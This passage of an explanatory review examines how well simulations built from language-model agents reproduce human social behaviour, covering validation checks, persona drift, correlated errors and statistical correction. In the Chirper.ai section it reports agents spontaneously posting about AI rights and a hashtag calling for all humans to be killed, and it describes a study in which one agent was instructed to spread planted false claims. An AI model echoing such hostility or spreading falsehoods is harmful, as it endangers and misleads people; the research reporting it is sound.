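- **Unawareness:** the model can't work out from the prompt which experiment it is in.
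- **Realism:** researchers check claims about people against data on people, not only against a theoretical model.

Zhou and colleagues could assess 34 of the studies, and only three satisfied every principle. They report that 90.7% broke at least one, although 31 of 34 is 91.2%. When they gave the studies' prompts to five models, the models identified the experiment in 47.6% of cases on average. The same models judged 65.3% of the prompts too controlling, but this figure is probably too high because the models often mistook a personality description for steering.

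Satisfying all six principles doesn't make a simulation realistic. Of the three simulations that satisfy them, Smallville's designers never compared it with a real village, and OASIS's agents followed the crowd more than people do.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated five experiments with designs that followed their principles more closely:

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | New design |
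|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed it | 32.8% believed it |
| Friendships and enmities among three agents | Agents had personalities and inferred relationships from conversation | 60.7% balanced | 34.4% balanced |
| Passing a message along a chain | No instruction to be accurate | Meaning changed slowly | Meaning changed faster |
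| Following the crowd | Discussion replaced a count of others' answers | Agents often switched answers | Less switching, and sometimes none |
| Growth of a friendship network | Conversations replaced a list of friend counts | Poor fit to a power law (R² = 0.56) | Good fit (R² = 0.93) |

They say such effects often vanish or reverse. In the figures above, most of the effects shrank, and the last one came closer to real data. A power law here means that a few agents have very many friends and most have few, as on Twitter.

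The friendship experiment provides the best evidence of copying. According to balance theory, trios tend towards certain stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original design, the prompt told agents who was friends with whom, and the agents often cited the theory when explaining their decisions. Making the experiment harder to recognise reduced the share of balanced trios more than giving the agents personalities did, and adding interaction alone hardly changed it. However, the new design also used a program to classify relationships from the tone of agents' descriptions. Errors by that program could make balanced trios look unbalanced, so the true drop may be smaller.

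The fake-news result shows why emergence and realism need separate tests. If agents show confirmation bias because their prompt includes it as an instruction, the bias hasn't emerged. But real people do have confirmation bias, and without the instruction the agents often asked for independent verification before believing a story, which is more caution than many readers show. A modeller who wants realistic readers could reasonably put the bias back in, much as the Bass rule includes the influence of neighbours by hand, but it would be a mistake to then report the bias as a discovery.

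A more direct test of emergence is to remove the interaction and see whether the result changes. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports this test on simulations of a South Korean citizen panel on whether to resume building the Shin-Kori nuclear plant. Support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.3% in the real panel. In the simulations, deliberation moved support by up to 18 percentage points, and all six models ended with a majority for halting construction.

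Agents that thought the question through alone ended within 9 points of those that deliberated, so most of the outcome seems to come from the models rather than the debate. Agents were less likely to change sides when an argument came from another participant than when it had no stated source. The models knew about the real case, but they do not seem to have simply copied its result, since doing so would have made them more accurate. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the real panel.

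### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network on which every user is a language-model agent. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of its agents, from April 2023 to May 2024. The agents can post, reply, search and follow one another, and the software keeps a memory of each agent's actions. Most start with a persona, called a backstory, but 4,805 had none. People create the agents and then leave them alone, so the site shows how a society of models behaves, whether or not people would behave the same way.

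Some of the network's basic features resemble those of human networks. Agents were 1.9 times as likely to follow agents whose posts were similar to their own, and 43% of follows were mutual. Over time, agents' posts moved away from their backstories and became more like their neighbours' posts. Posts by agents with no backstory also became more like their neighbours'. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence. Neighbours would also become more alike if all the agents drifted towards one style, and there is some sign that they did, because the posts became increasingly easy for detection software to identify as machine-written.

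The larger structure was less human:

| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering by politics | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Clustering by toxic posting | 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Political polarisation | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |

The clustering measure is 0 when agents connect without regard to group and 1 when they connect only within their own group. The agents were therefore more divided in opinion than people, but their connections were less clustered by group. The polarisation figure covers only agents with a clear political leaning, which may inflate it. Unusually many agents also had 10 to 25 connections, a pattern that earlier researchers had attributed to bots on human networks.

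Hashemi and Macy describe some of the agents' topics as completely novel, including AI rights and a hashtag calling for all humans to be killed. These topics had little to do with the backstories, so the agents didn't simply take them from their prompts. But stories about machines turning on their makers are much older than language models, and the training text must contain plenty of them, so the model may have learned these topics in training even though they were new to the site.

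Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that groups of language-model agents deserve study for their own sake. In older research on learning by groups of programs, each program typically started with no knowledge of society. Because language models start with a great deal, researchers need to find out how that knowledge combines with the situation an agent meets. This seems a better question than whether a pattern is copied or emergent, because many patterns will be partly both. The question also matters in practice, since companies are starting to deploy agents that deal with one another, and an odd convention among them could do harm even if no human group would adopt it.

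### Events after the end of training

A model can't have memorised the public's reaction to an event that happened after its training text ends. Such events are therefore a good test of prediction, as long as the model can't search the web.

GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) prompted the model to answer questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The partisan difference in its answers ran in the same direction as in real surveys in 84% of cases, while guessing would match about half. The researchers also sorted more than 4,500 of the model's justifications by theme. Much of the gap between the parties corresponded to differences in how they appealed to freedom, safety and trust in institutions.

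Americans had argued for decades about what a government may require of them, so the model could apply those positions to a COVID-19 mask mandate, which nobody had yet argued about. However, the 84% measures only how often the model correctly predicted which party was more in favour. A model that predicted a gap of 5 points where the real gap was 40 would still count as right, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 could have forecast how many people would wear masks.

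Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the split was largely consistent with existing ideology. Party leaders could still have had considerable influence. They draw on the same ideology when they choose a position, so the model would have made the same predictions whether voters followed their principles or their leaders.

The same kind of analogy failed for the war in Ukraine. Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) found that ChatGPT reproduced ideological differences in survey answers well, with correlations typically above 0.85, but was much worse at reproducing differences by age, race and gender. It also exaggerated ideological differences on issues that arose after its training. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* reports that simulated liberals mostly opposed American involvement in Ukraine and compared it to the Iraq war, while simulated conservatives supported it.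 Most experts would have expected much the same at the start of the decade, but liberals became the stronger supporters of aid.

In both cases, the model extended an old pattern to a new issue. The pattern held for masks but not for Ukraine, and the training text alone couldn't show which would happen, because that depended on later events, including which politicians took up the cause and which turned against it. Kozlowski and colleagues expect such failures when movements or public figures create new ways of talking about an issue, and suggest using these failures to identify when public debate changed course. This would work only if the model represented the old opinions accurately. Otherwise, a wrong prediction might just reflect a mistake about those opinions.

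A model can't predict with certainty whether a particular analogy will hold, but its simulations could reflect how often such analogies fail. Suppose a party's traditional stance predicts its position on new issues four times in five. Over many runs of a simulation, the parties should then take the unexpected sides in about a fifth of them. If every run produces hawkish conservatives and dovish liberals, the simulation is overconfident, even if the real parties end up taking those sides.

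The herders' quota is similar. A model could predict from fishing quotas and water rationing that some herders will cheat, and that more will cheat if nobody checks. But those cases can't show whether a respected elder will denounce the quota in its first week. A researcher could run the simulation with and without the elder's speech, but would still have to estimate how likely the speech was.

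## How errors in single agents change a simulation's result

Suppose a simulated herder called Ilka tells her neighbour Bram that the elder spoke against the quota. The simulation's log contains no such speech, so Ilka's claim is a fabrication. Like the false memory that Novy suggested to Stony, the claim enters Bram's memory stream, where a later reflection shortens it to "The elder opposes the quota", with no mention of Ilka. When Bram decides how many animals to graze, the retrieval step scores this memory as highly relevant. He grazes five animals too many and tells two neighbours that he did so because the elder opposes the quota.

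The kind of ledger check that exposes an invented payment would not detect this error, because Bram owns the animals and the software correctly records them on the pasture. But the false claim has changed how much grass is left, and a researcher who looked only at the grass might conclude that quotas cause overgrazing.

### How far planted claims spread

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly tracked 540 false claims they had written, such as one that a pop group had added a member who doesn't exist. In the main runs, they instructed one agent to promote a claim, while five others could accept it, reject it or remain uncertain. Over ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web. The promoter and any agent that accepted the claim added articles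 to this web.

Without any of this information, the ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, average acceptance ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, with GPT-5.5 at 50%. Silencing the promoter halfway through made almost no difference in the two small models tested this way. Corrections helped more. Sending one to every Qwen3-8B agent cut acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%, while a reminder to think independently cut it only to 79.7%.

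Most of this spread happened through search, whereas Ilka's claim passed from agent to agent. Qwen3-8B agents that could only search accepted 85.0% of claims, compared with 27.5% for agents that could only talk and 6.6% for agents with only their memories. The promoter's articles reached everyone through search, and acceptance stayed high even when the other agents published nothing. The 27.5% figure for conversation is the better guide for a village without a shared web.

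The researchers planted these claims and had an agent push them, so the results don't show how far a spontaneous error like Ilka's would spread. The results also include no human comparison, and a person who found several articles about a new band member might reasonably believe them. Accepting impossible claims is harder to excuse. Four Qwen models accepted, on average, 82% of claims that broke a mathematical definition, a physical law or a fixed institutional rule.

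### Errors that pass through and errors that grow

Taillandier and colleagues propose a way to measure what happens to an error between the single agent and the final result. A researcher corrupts a share ε of the agents' memories, runs the simulation with and without the corruption from the same random starting points, and records the difference E in the result. The exponent α in

*E ∝ ε^α*

then describes how the final error depends on the size of the original one. Suppose that corrupting 1% of the herders' memories puts three extra animals on the pasture by the end of the season:

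| Corrupted memories | Extra animals if α = 1 | Extra animals if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3 |
| 2% | 6 | 12 |
| 4% | 12 | 48 |

With an exponent of 1, doubling the corrupted memories doubles the final error, while with an exponent of 2 it quadruples the error. A simple rule can produce the second pattern. For example, a herder might break the quota only when two randomly chosen neighbours both repeat a rumour. If 5% of neighbours repeat it, the chance that the herder breaks the quota is 0.05², or 0.25%. If 10% repeat it, the chance is 1%, four times as high.

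The exponent α does not measure how fast an error grows over time. If every misled herder misleads one more each week, one misled herder becomes eight after three weeks, and two become sixteen. The error grows exponentially, but doubling the number of herders misled at the start only doubles the final number, so α is 1. Taillandier and colleagues therefore want researchers to report growth over time separately from the exponent.

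These measures are proposals, and the review doesn't estimate them for any simulation. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, raising the number of promoters from one to five, with five other agents, increased acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.03, because a single promoter had already convinced most of the agents that could be convinced. An exponent estimated from large errors may therefore not predict the effect of small ones.

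### Drift towards the model's default

Agents can also go wrong by becoming more alike. For this, Taillandier and colleagues propose a homogenisation index,

*index(t) = 1 − Var(t) ÷ Var(0)*,

where Var(t) is the variance of the agents' answers at time t. If the variance of the herders' ratings of the quota falls from 4 to 1, the index is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. It is 0 if the variance hasn't changed, 1 if everyone gives the same answer, and negative if opinions have spread out.

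This kind of error levels off instead of growing. If every run ends with the agents near the model's default answer, the runs will agree, and the simulation will look reliable even though its results differ from real people's behaviour by the same amount each time.

Real herders may also come to agree after a season of talking, so a high index doesn't prove there is an error. Taillandier and colleagues therefore pair the index with the agents' average distance from the model's default. A low index can also mislead, because a population that lacks variety from the start, like the ten simulated herders who all gave middling ratings, could keep an index of 0 throughout.

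The review's account of how drift unfolds is also a hypothesis. It proposes that agents keep to their personas at first. As their histories outgrow the prompt, the software retrieves only fragments, and the agents' commitments weaken. Later, the software summarises earlier summaries, and the details that distinguished one agent from another disappear. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 version of the review, along with another paper, as indicating that personas "reliably decay" towards an average, which is a stronger claim than the current version makes.

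Experiments on drift have had mixed results. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. But Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* that most of the damage came earlier. They built 1,238 personas from World Values Survey respondents and had each hold about six conversations with others. Another model then judged whether the agents expressed their assigned values.

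Only 44.2% of GPT-4o's personas, 44.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 32.1% of Gemma 4 E4B's did so in their first two conversations. Between 1.9% and 6.4% changed noticeably after that. In a smaller test that left out details such as age, job and country, GPT-4o's figure rose to 71%, so the personal details seem to have weakened the effect of the assigned values.

The population's final mix of values still differed from the assigned one. The researchers assigned 10.3% of personas values that were both traditional and focused on economic and physical security. By the end, the judge put 18.4% of GPT-4o's personas and 39.2% of Gemma's in that group. Atif and colleagues attribute this distortion to repeated interaction, but they compare the final values with the assigned ones, not with those the agents first expressed. Since few personas drifted, most of the distortion was probably there from the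 start. Some rare combinations of values also became more common, so the agents did not all converge on one default. Six conversations are too few, however, to show what would happen in a simulation that runs for months.

### Right totals from the wrong individuals

A simulation can follow a group's overall course even if the simulated members don't behave like the real ones. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) simulated a large experiment in which people repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. One network was a grid of 625 players with about four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The researchers called the two choices green and brown in the prompts to make the game harder to recognise.

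Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its results were closest to people's, so its good match on average cooperation is partly due to that selection. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the two networks ended with similar levels.

The agents matched people's individual behaviour less well. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The standard deviations were close on the uneven network (16 points for people and 15 for agents), but they were far apart on both networks when the connections changed every round.

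The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. People's chance of cooperating changes roughly in a straight line with the share of neighbours who have just cooperated, while the agents' responses were often steeper and less regular. On the grid, agents that had just defected responded in the opposite direction from people.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared the agents with a much simpler model, in which every player cooperates with the same fixed probability. On the uneven network with fixed connections, the spread of individual cooperation rates was closer to the human spread in this model than among the agents (a Wasserstein distance of 0.074 against 0.091). The simple model had an advantage because the researchers set its probability to the human average, but its players do not reason about their neighbours. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who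 chose at random improved some measures, but did not make the remaining agents follow the rules people use.

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, found a similar division in a simulated technology forum. They modelled it on a section of Voat, a site that worked like Reddit, and ran it 30 times for 30 days each. To allow for hostile posts, they used a model without the usual safety training. They then compared the runs with 30 real periods of the same length:

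| Measure | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Average thread size | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Average toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Share of connected users in the central core | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Clustering (how often a user's contacts are also in contact) | 0.017 | 0.004 |
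| Pairs of users in contact more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% |

The researchers count the first three measures as matches because the 99% confidence intervals overlap, though only just for daily active users. Nearly all the simulated topics also had a counterpart on Voat. But the researchers had set the forum's growth and activity from Voat's records and supplied links that Voat users had posted, so these matches were partly a result of the setup. Most of the measures that the simulation failed to match concern how users deal with one another, which the agents had to produce themselves. Tomašević and colleagues suggest that repeated contact was scarce partly because the agents had no memory of earlier encounters.

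The toxicity figures show how two errors can partly cancel in an average. Simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were about 15% less toxic, so the overall average was only a fifth too high. A site owner who used this simulation to test a filter on opening posts would greatly overestimate how much hostility the filter would remove.

### Why the individual rules matter when a policy changes

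Modellers call it equifinality when different individual rules produce the same overall result. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which different rules produce exactly the same result until a policy changes. Two people each choose one of two options at random, then choose again, and they succeed if their second choices match. The first person always repeats her choice. The second can't see her choice and repeats his own, so they succeed half the time.

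A new rule reveals the first person's choice to the second. A real second person copies that choice, so the pair always succeeds, but a simulated one picks the opposite, so the pair always fails. The rule therefore raises the success rate from 50% to 100% among real people and lowers it from 50% to 0% in the simulation.

In both cases, each person chooses each option half the time before and after the change, so a researcher who compared only these individual frequencies would find perfect agreement. Data on success rates from before the change wouldn't distinguish the two pairs either, because they behaved identically then. The researcher also couldn't read the simulated person's rule and question it, as one could with the Bass rule.

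Zheng and colleagues also tested how well models reproduce the effects of changes like this, using 30 tasks based on classic human studies. The best model scored 0.847 when it stated the direction of each effect and 0.453 when it had to produce the effect by simulating the participants. Effects that depended on longer chains of causes were harder to reproduce. Errors accumulating along the chain could explain this, though the longer tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

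Researchers can test whether interaction matters by running agents without letting them interact, as in the simulations of the South Korean panel. Taillandier and colleagues propose instead keeping the same network and timetable but replacing each agent with a program that ignores its neighbours. For example, if simulated herders choose the north pasture in 30% of their decisions, each replacement program chooses north with a fixed probability of 0.3. The researcher runs both versions many times and tests whether the results differ by less than a margin set beforehand from the ordinary variation between runs. If the difference is within that margin, the agents' conversations had no measurable effect on the outcome under those conditions.

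The probabilities here come from the language agents themselves, whereas the simple model in the cooperation study used the human average to see how closely a program without interaction could match people. The researcher also needs to repeat the test under every policy of interest, because in the example with two people, fixed probabilities would reproduce the success rate before the new rule but not after it.

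Both versions need many complete runs, because agents that influence one another don't provide independent evidence. If 1,000 agents talk to one another for a month, their shared outcome is one observation, and counting it as 1,000 would make the result look far more certain than it is. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reanalysing published simulations with matching runs in which the agents don't interact.

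### Whether small differences compound

Ye and colleagues argue that the effects of small design choices can build up as agents interact and change a simulation's result. They call this a butterfly effect. They found that changing the layout of a persona can change cooperation by 76 percentage points. This shows that the result is sensitive to layout, but it isn't clear evidence that the effect built up through interaction. Both agents in each pair had the new layout, so each may have behaved differently from the start.

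The format of a persona also affected an agent playing alone against a fixed program. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned two more points per round, on a scale from 0 to 5, when its persona was in a table rather than a plain paragraph. To show that interaction makes the effect grow, a researcher could change the personas of one, then two, then four agents in a large group and estimate the exponent α.

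Their other experiment put 100 agents with fixed opinions on a social network for 15 rounds. Showing each agent ten recent posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing the length of the agents' memory, or how often they were active, had no significant effect. The result is therefore more sensitive to some design choices than others, and a modeller can't assume that a minor-looking choice is harmless or that every choice matters.

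### Good reasons for bad decisions

These errors are easier to miss because language agents explain themselves well. Suppose Bram puts out fifteen animals when his limit is ten, and says he has cut back since the dry spring to let the grass recover. He sounds like a careful herder, but the log shows that he has just added five animals.

Taillandier and colleagues use the term "Fluency Fallacy" for evaluators' failure to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when both come with fluent explanations. They connect it to psychological research showing that people tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. They also cite a test by Jones and Bergen in which judges talked to a person and a model, and picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. An agent can evidently sound human without making the decisions people would make.

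To measure the problem, the review proposes having evaluators rate how plausible each decision seems, then checking the decisions against the simulation's rules and records. The index is

*1 − AUC*,

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one. If two valid decisions get ratings of 9 and 6, and two invalid ones get 8 and 5, the valid decision wins three of the four possible comparisons. AUC is then 0.75 and the index 0.25. An index of 0.5 means that the ratings are no better than guesses, and a higher one means that the invalid decisions tend to seem more plausible.

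The review also proposes this index without measuring it. A poor score wouldn't show that fluency was the cause, since the decisions might be hard to judge. A researcher could separate these causes by showing one group of evaluators only the logged actions and another group the same actions with the agents' explanations. If the second group scored worse, the explanations would be misleading them.

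Changing the circumstances can also help show whether an agent's stated reason determined its decision. If Bram's decision depends on the dry spring, he should act differently after a wet one. If he still puts out fifteen animals and gives an equally good reason, the dry spring probably did not determine his original decision.

### When individual errors cancel out

In a large population, random variation between agents largely averages out, but an error they all share does not. The simulated tenant described earlier had a 9% chance of joining a rent strike. Among 100 tenants like her, the share who strike would typically vary by about 3 percentage points from run to run, and among 10,000 by about 0.3 points. But if half of the real tenants would strike, both simulations would be about 41 points too low.

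Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error is left after averaging. They collected 2.5 million estimates from 15 open-weight models on questions with numerical answers that people can only estimate roughly. For each model, they separated the error that all its answers to a question share from the variation between those answers. If the shared part has variance A across questions and the independent part has variance B, then averaging N answers leaves an expected squared error of

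*μ² + A + B ÷ N*,

where μ is the model's overall bias. More answers reduce only the last term. With ρ = A ÷ (A + B), the number of independent answers that N answers are worth is

*N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)*.

For the typical model, the correlation (ρ) between errors in answers to the same question was 0.906, so thirty answers were worth 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent answers. Using a team of thirty agents instead of one reduced error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had shared no error, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

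Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error the agents shared. Their agreement was therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy.

Mixing different models reduces error only modestly. Teams that combined five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found no mixture that beat the most accurate model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer, so more accurate models may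 not solve the problem.

Specialist subjects show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model was right.

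The figures from these tests don't apply directly to a simulated village, because the tests have right answers and simulated people are supposed to differ. But the reasoning about shared error still applies. If a model underestimates how often people retaliate after a bad offer, every agent that runs on it will tend to be too forgiving, and adding more agents won't correct this.

Even independent errors cancel only if the result depends on an average. Suppose every herder in a real village keeps ten animals, the legal limit, but a simulation wrongly has half of them keep nine and half keep eleven. The total number of animals and the amount of grass left are still correct. But if an inspector fines anyone with more than ten, the simulation will predict fines for half the herders, when in reality nobody would pay one.

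## What simulated populations can support and how to check them

How accurate simulated people need to be depends on what they are used for. A simulated village that wrongly predicts fines for half its herders is no help in deciding how large the fine should be, but a new inspector could still use it to rehearse an argument with an angry herder.

### Four uses, from practice to policy

Training and role play need the least evidence. The simulated herder has to respond sensibly for ten minutes, and it matters little whether anyone like him lives in the village. Zeng and colleagues include such uses, along with mock trials and clinical role play, in the "comfort zones" of language agents, because the conversation runs at its natural speed and nobody has to use it to find a pattern across a whole population. Believability ratings are reasonable evidence here, but they don't show that the practice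 works. A herder as agreeable as Smallville's Isabella would give in too easily, so trainers should check whether inspectors who practised handle real herders better than those who didn't.

The standard is somewhat higher for generating hypotheses and trying out study designs, though a later study with real people can catch a false lead. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, describe a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it on simulated participants. Twelve social scientists each tried it on a study they knew, and together they reviewed 98 details the tool had flagged, for example as missing or contradictory. They found it useful for understanding published procedures and for testing a design before recruiting anyone, but stressed that simulated results can't replace human ones.

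Researchers can use simulated participants to find a badly worded question more easily than to find a true hypothesis. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 experiments in psychology and management. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

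Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 10 are true, and a model approves about 8 of the true ideas and 75 of the 90 false ones. Only about one in ten of the approved ideas is true, which is no better than choosing at random. This example is pessimistic, because the two approval rates may come from different models and some effects that missed significance in people may be real. Ranking ideas by the predicted size of the effect should also work better than approving every significant one. But small effects remain a problem. In an earlier study by Manning and colleagues, a model predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects correctly, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

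A researcher who uses a mechanism to explain an outcome needs evidence about the mechanism itself. For example, a researcher who says that herders overgraze because they copy their neighbours has to show that real herders copy in that way, since a simulation can produce the right amount of grass even if its herders behave differently from real ones.

Forecasting a policy's effect needs the most checking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers build the policy into the simulated platform and measure its effect on the group over many runs.

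Piao and colleagues used AgentSociety in this way to study a universal basic income. Running the simulation many times reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't show that agents respond to the policy as people would. The predicted size of the effect also has to be accurate, because a policy with a small benefit may not be worth its cost.

### How much the method can claim

Anthis and colleagues (2025) argued that simulation with language models is a promising research method. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) summarise the method's main attraction in this argument as removing the practical barriers to collecting data, provided that researchers deal with bias and lack of variety. Other advocates want to simulate people who are hard to recruit, or experiments too risky to run, such as new versions of the Stanford prison experiment.

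These cases also have the least human data to check against. Anthis and colleagues' own review covered 53 studies that compared models with people. According to Hullman and colleagues, it found only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, that tested the models on new scenarios. The evidence for the method's promise therefore comes largely from situations that researchers had already studied.

If agents match people's average but vary too little, Wu and colleagues recommend making only qualitative claims about the group, such as that opinions converge. They advise against relying on exact proportions or on one agent's reasons. Their example is a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but it chose other numbers much less often.

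This is sensible advice, but lack of variety can change qualitative results too. Suppose each of ten herders will break a quota once enough others have. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first herder's violation leads the second to break the quota, then the third, until all ten have. The average herder needs 4.5 others. If five simulated herders need four others and five need five, the average is the same, but nobody goes first and everyone obeys. Wu and colleagues do list tipping points among the questions that require realistic variety, so a researcher has to decide whether a question is of this kind before relying on qualitative claims.

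### Whether perfect agents would make good models

Zeng and colleagues argue that language agents would often be too detailed to make good models even if developers fixed every technical fault. A model is useful because it leaves out detail, and the Bass rule leaves out nearly all of it.

Zeng and colleagues describe one dilemma about how a cautious agent, Stony, decides whether to adopt a new product. If his prompt says that four of his ten neighbours have adopted it and that he has seen two advertisements, the model can decide from these numbers. The conversations between agents then become unnecessary, and the simulation is following a rule again, although an unwritten one. If Stony decides from his conversations instead, he and another agent, Novy, might spend their one conversation of the year on the weather. The modeller therefore tells them to discuss the product, stops them after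 ten turns and requires a yes or no. Zeng and colleagues call this a move from modelling decisions towards "staging decisions".

But a researcher can measure an unwritten rule. She could simulate Stony's decision a thousand times for each number of adopting neighbours, from none to ten. Under the Bass rule, his chance of adopting would rise steadily from 1% to about 16%. If his chance under the language model stayed near 1% until six neighbours had adopted and then jumped to 60%, that would suggest a new hypothesis, that cautious people wait for a majority. She could write this as an explicit rule and test it on real sales.

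Simulations with language agents are also harder to adjust when the simulated product spreads too fast. A modeller using a Bass model can lower q, the imitation coefficient, but one using language agents has to rewrite personas or change the memory system without knowing in advance what either change will do. Better design can reduce this problem. For example, Manning and Horton's theory-based prompts have numerical weights that a modeller can adjust. But raising the share of agents described as cautious doesn't determine how cautiously the model makes them act, and a new version of the model might make them act differently.

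The objection applies more strongly to explanation than to forecasting. If simulated households responded to a subsidy exactly as real ones would, a government could use the forecast without understanding why they responded that way, much as a doctor can prescribe a drug without knowing how it works. Such a simulation could also help with explanation, because researchers could remove the advertisements or the conversations and see what changed. Zeng and colleagues' own ratings partly reflect this difference. They rate language agents a weak fit for explanation and a mixed fit for prediction, with more promise for predicting individuals than whole systems.

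### The checks researchers use

Language-model agents make errors, so researchers have to check them. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language agents to simulate human behaviour. They looked for a check that fits the simulation's purpose, evidence from human data or preregistered experiments, and results that hold across several runs.

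Fifteen of the studies relied entirely on subjective checks, and twenty-two used them as their main method. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence. Fourteen mainly compared their results with well-known social patterns, twelve mainly compared them with human data, and twelve used the judgement of people or language models. Some studies are counted more than once.

Each check can miss something. Agents that form echo chambers match a well-known pattern, but the model may have learned that pattern from published research. A language model's rating of its own output provides hardly any independent evidence that the output is realistic. Human data help only if they measure the behaviour being studied. For a simulation of how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network, comparing what agents and people share after seeing a post would be more useful than comparing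 how they write.

One person did all the coding for this review. Its search ended in March 2025, so the counts may not describe newer work. A subjective check is sometimes appropriate, since believability matters in a training game. Larooij and Törnberg mainly object that many checks don't fit the simulation's purpose, which can also be true of objective checks.

Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 21 influential studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents with human data or published findings. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked the variety, and seven of those nine found less variety than among people. However, 20 of the 21 studies tested whether their results held after at least some changes to the setup.

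Researchers need to repeat their checks whenever they change the model, because a newer model can do worse than an older one. Lee (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models real people's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them answer another. The relationships between questionnaires resembled the human ones fairly well, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.73 across 139 pairs, mainly because the models got the directions right. But the newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures.

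### Resemblance and statistical correction

Most of these checks test whether simulated people resemble real ones closely enough to replace them. Hullman and colleagues argue that resemblance can't guarantee a valid result, even when a model is very accurate. In one demonstration they cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a statistical analysis using its labels was biased by about 30%, and the analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

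A simulated population can match the overall figure and still get the difference between groups wrong, because errors in one group can cancel errors in another. Suppose a village has equal numbers of older and younger herders, and 40% of the older ones and 60% of the younger ones support a quota. A model that predicts 45% and 55% gets the overall figure of 50% right, but the predicted difference between the groups is 10 percentage points, half the real difference of 20.

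The alternative is to measure the model's error on a random sample of people and subtract it. In the simplest case,

*corrected estimate = prediction for everyone − (prediction for the sample − the sample's real answer)*.

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of a district's 5,000 herders support a quota. Researchers ask 200 of them, chosen at random. The model predicts 58% support among these 200, but only 50% say yes, so its prediction was 8 points too high. Subtracting those 8 points from the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

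This is higher than the 50% in the sample because the model expected the sample to be slightly less favourable than the whole district. If the model can tell supporters from opponents, the sample probably contains a few too many opponents by chance. If it can't, the extra 2 points are just noise. A related method, prediction-powered inference, therefore estimates from the data how much of the adjustment to use:

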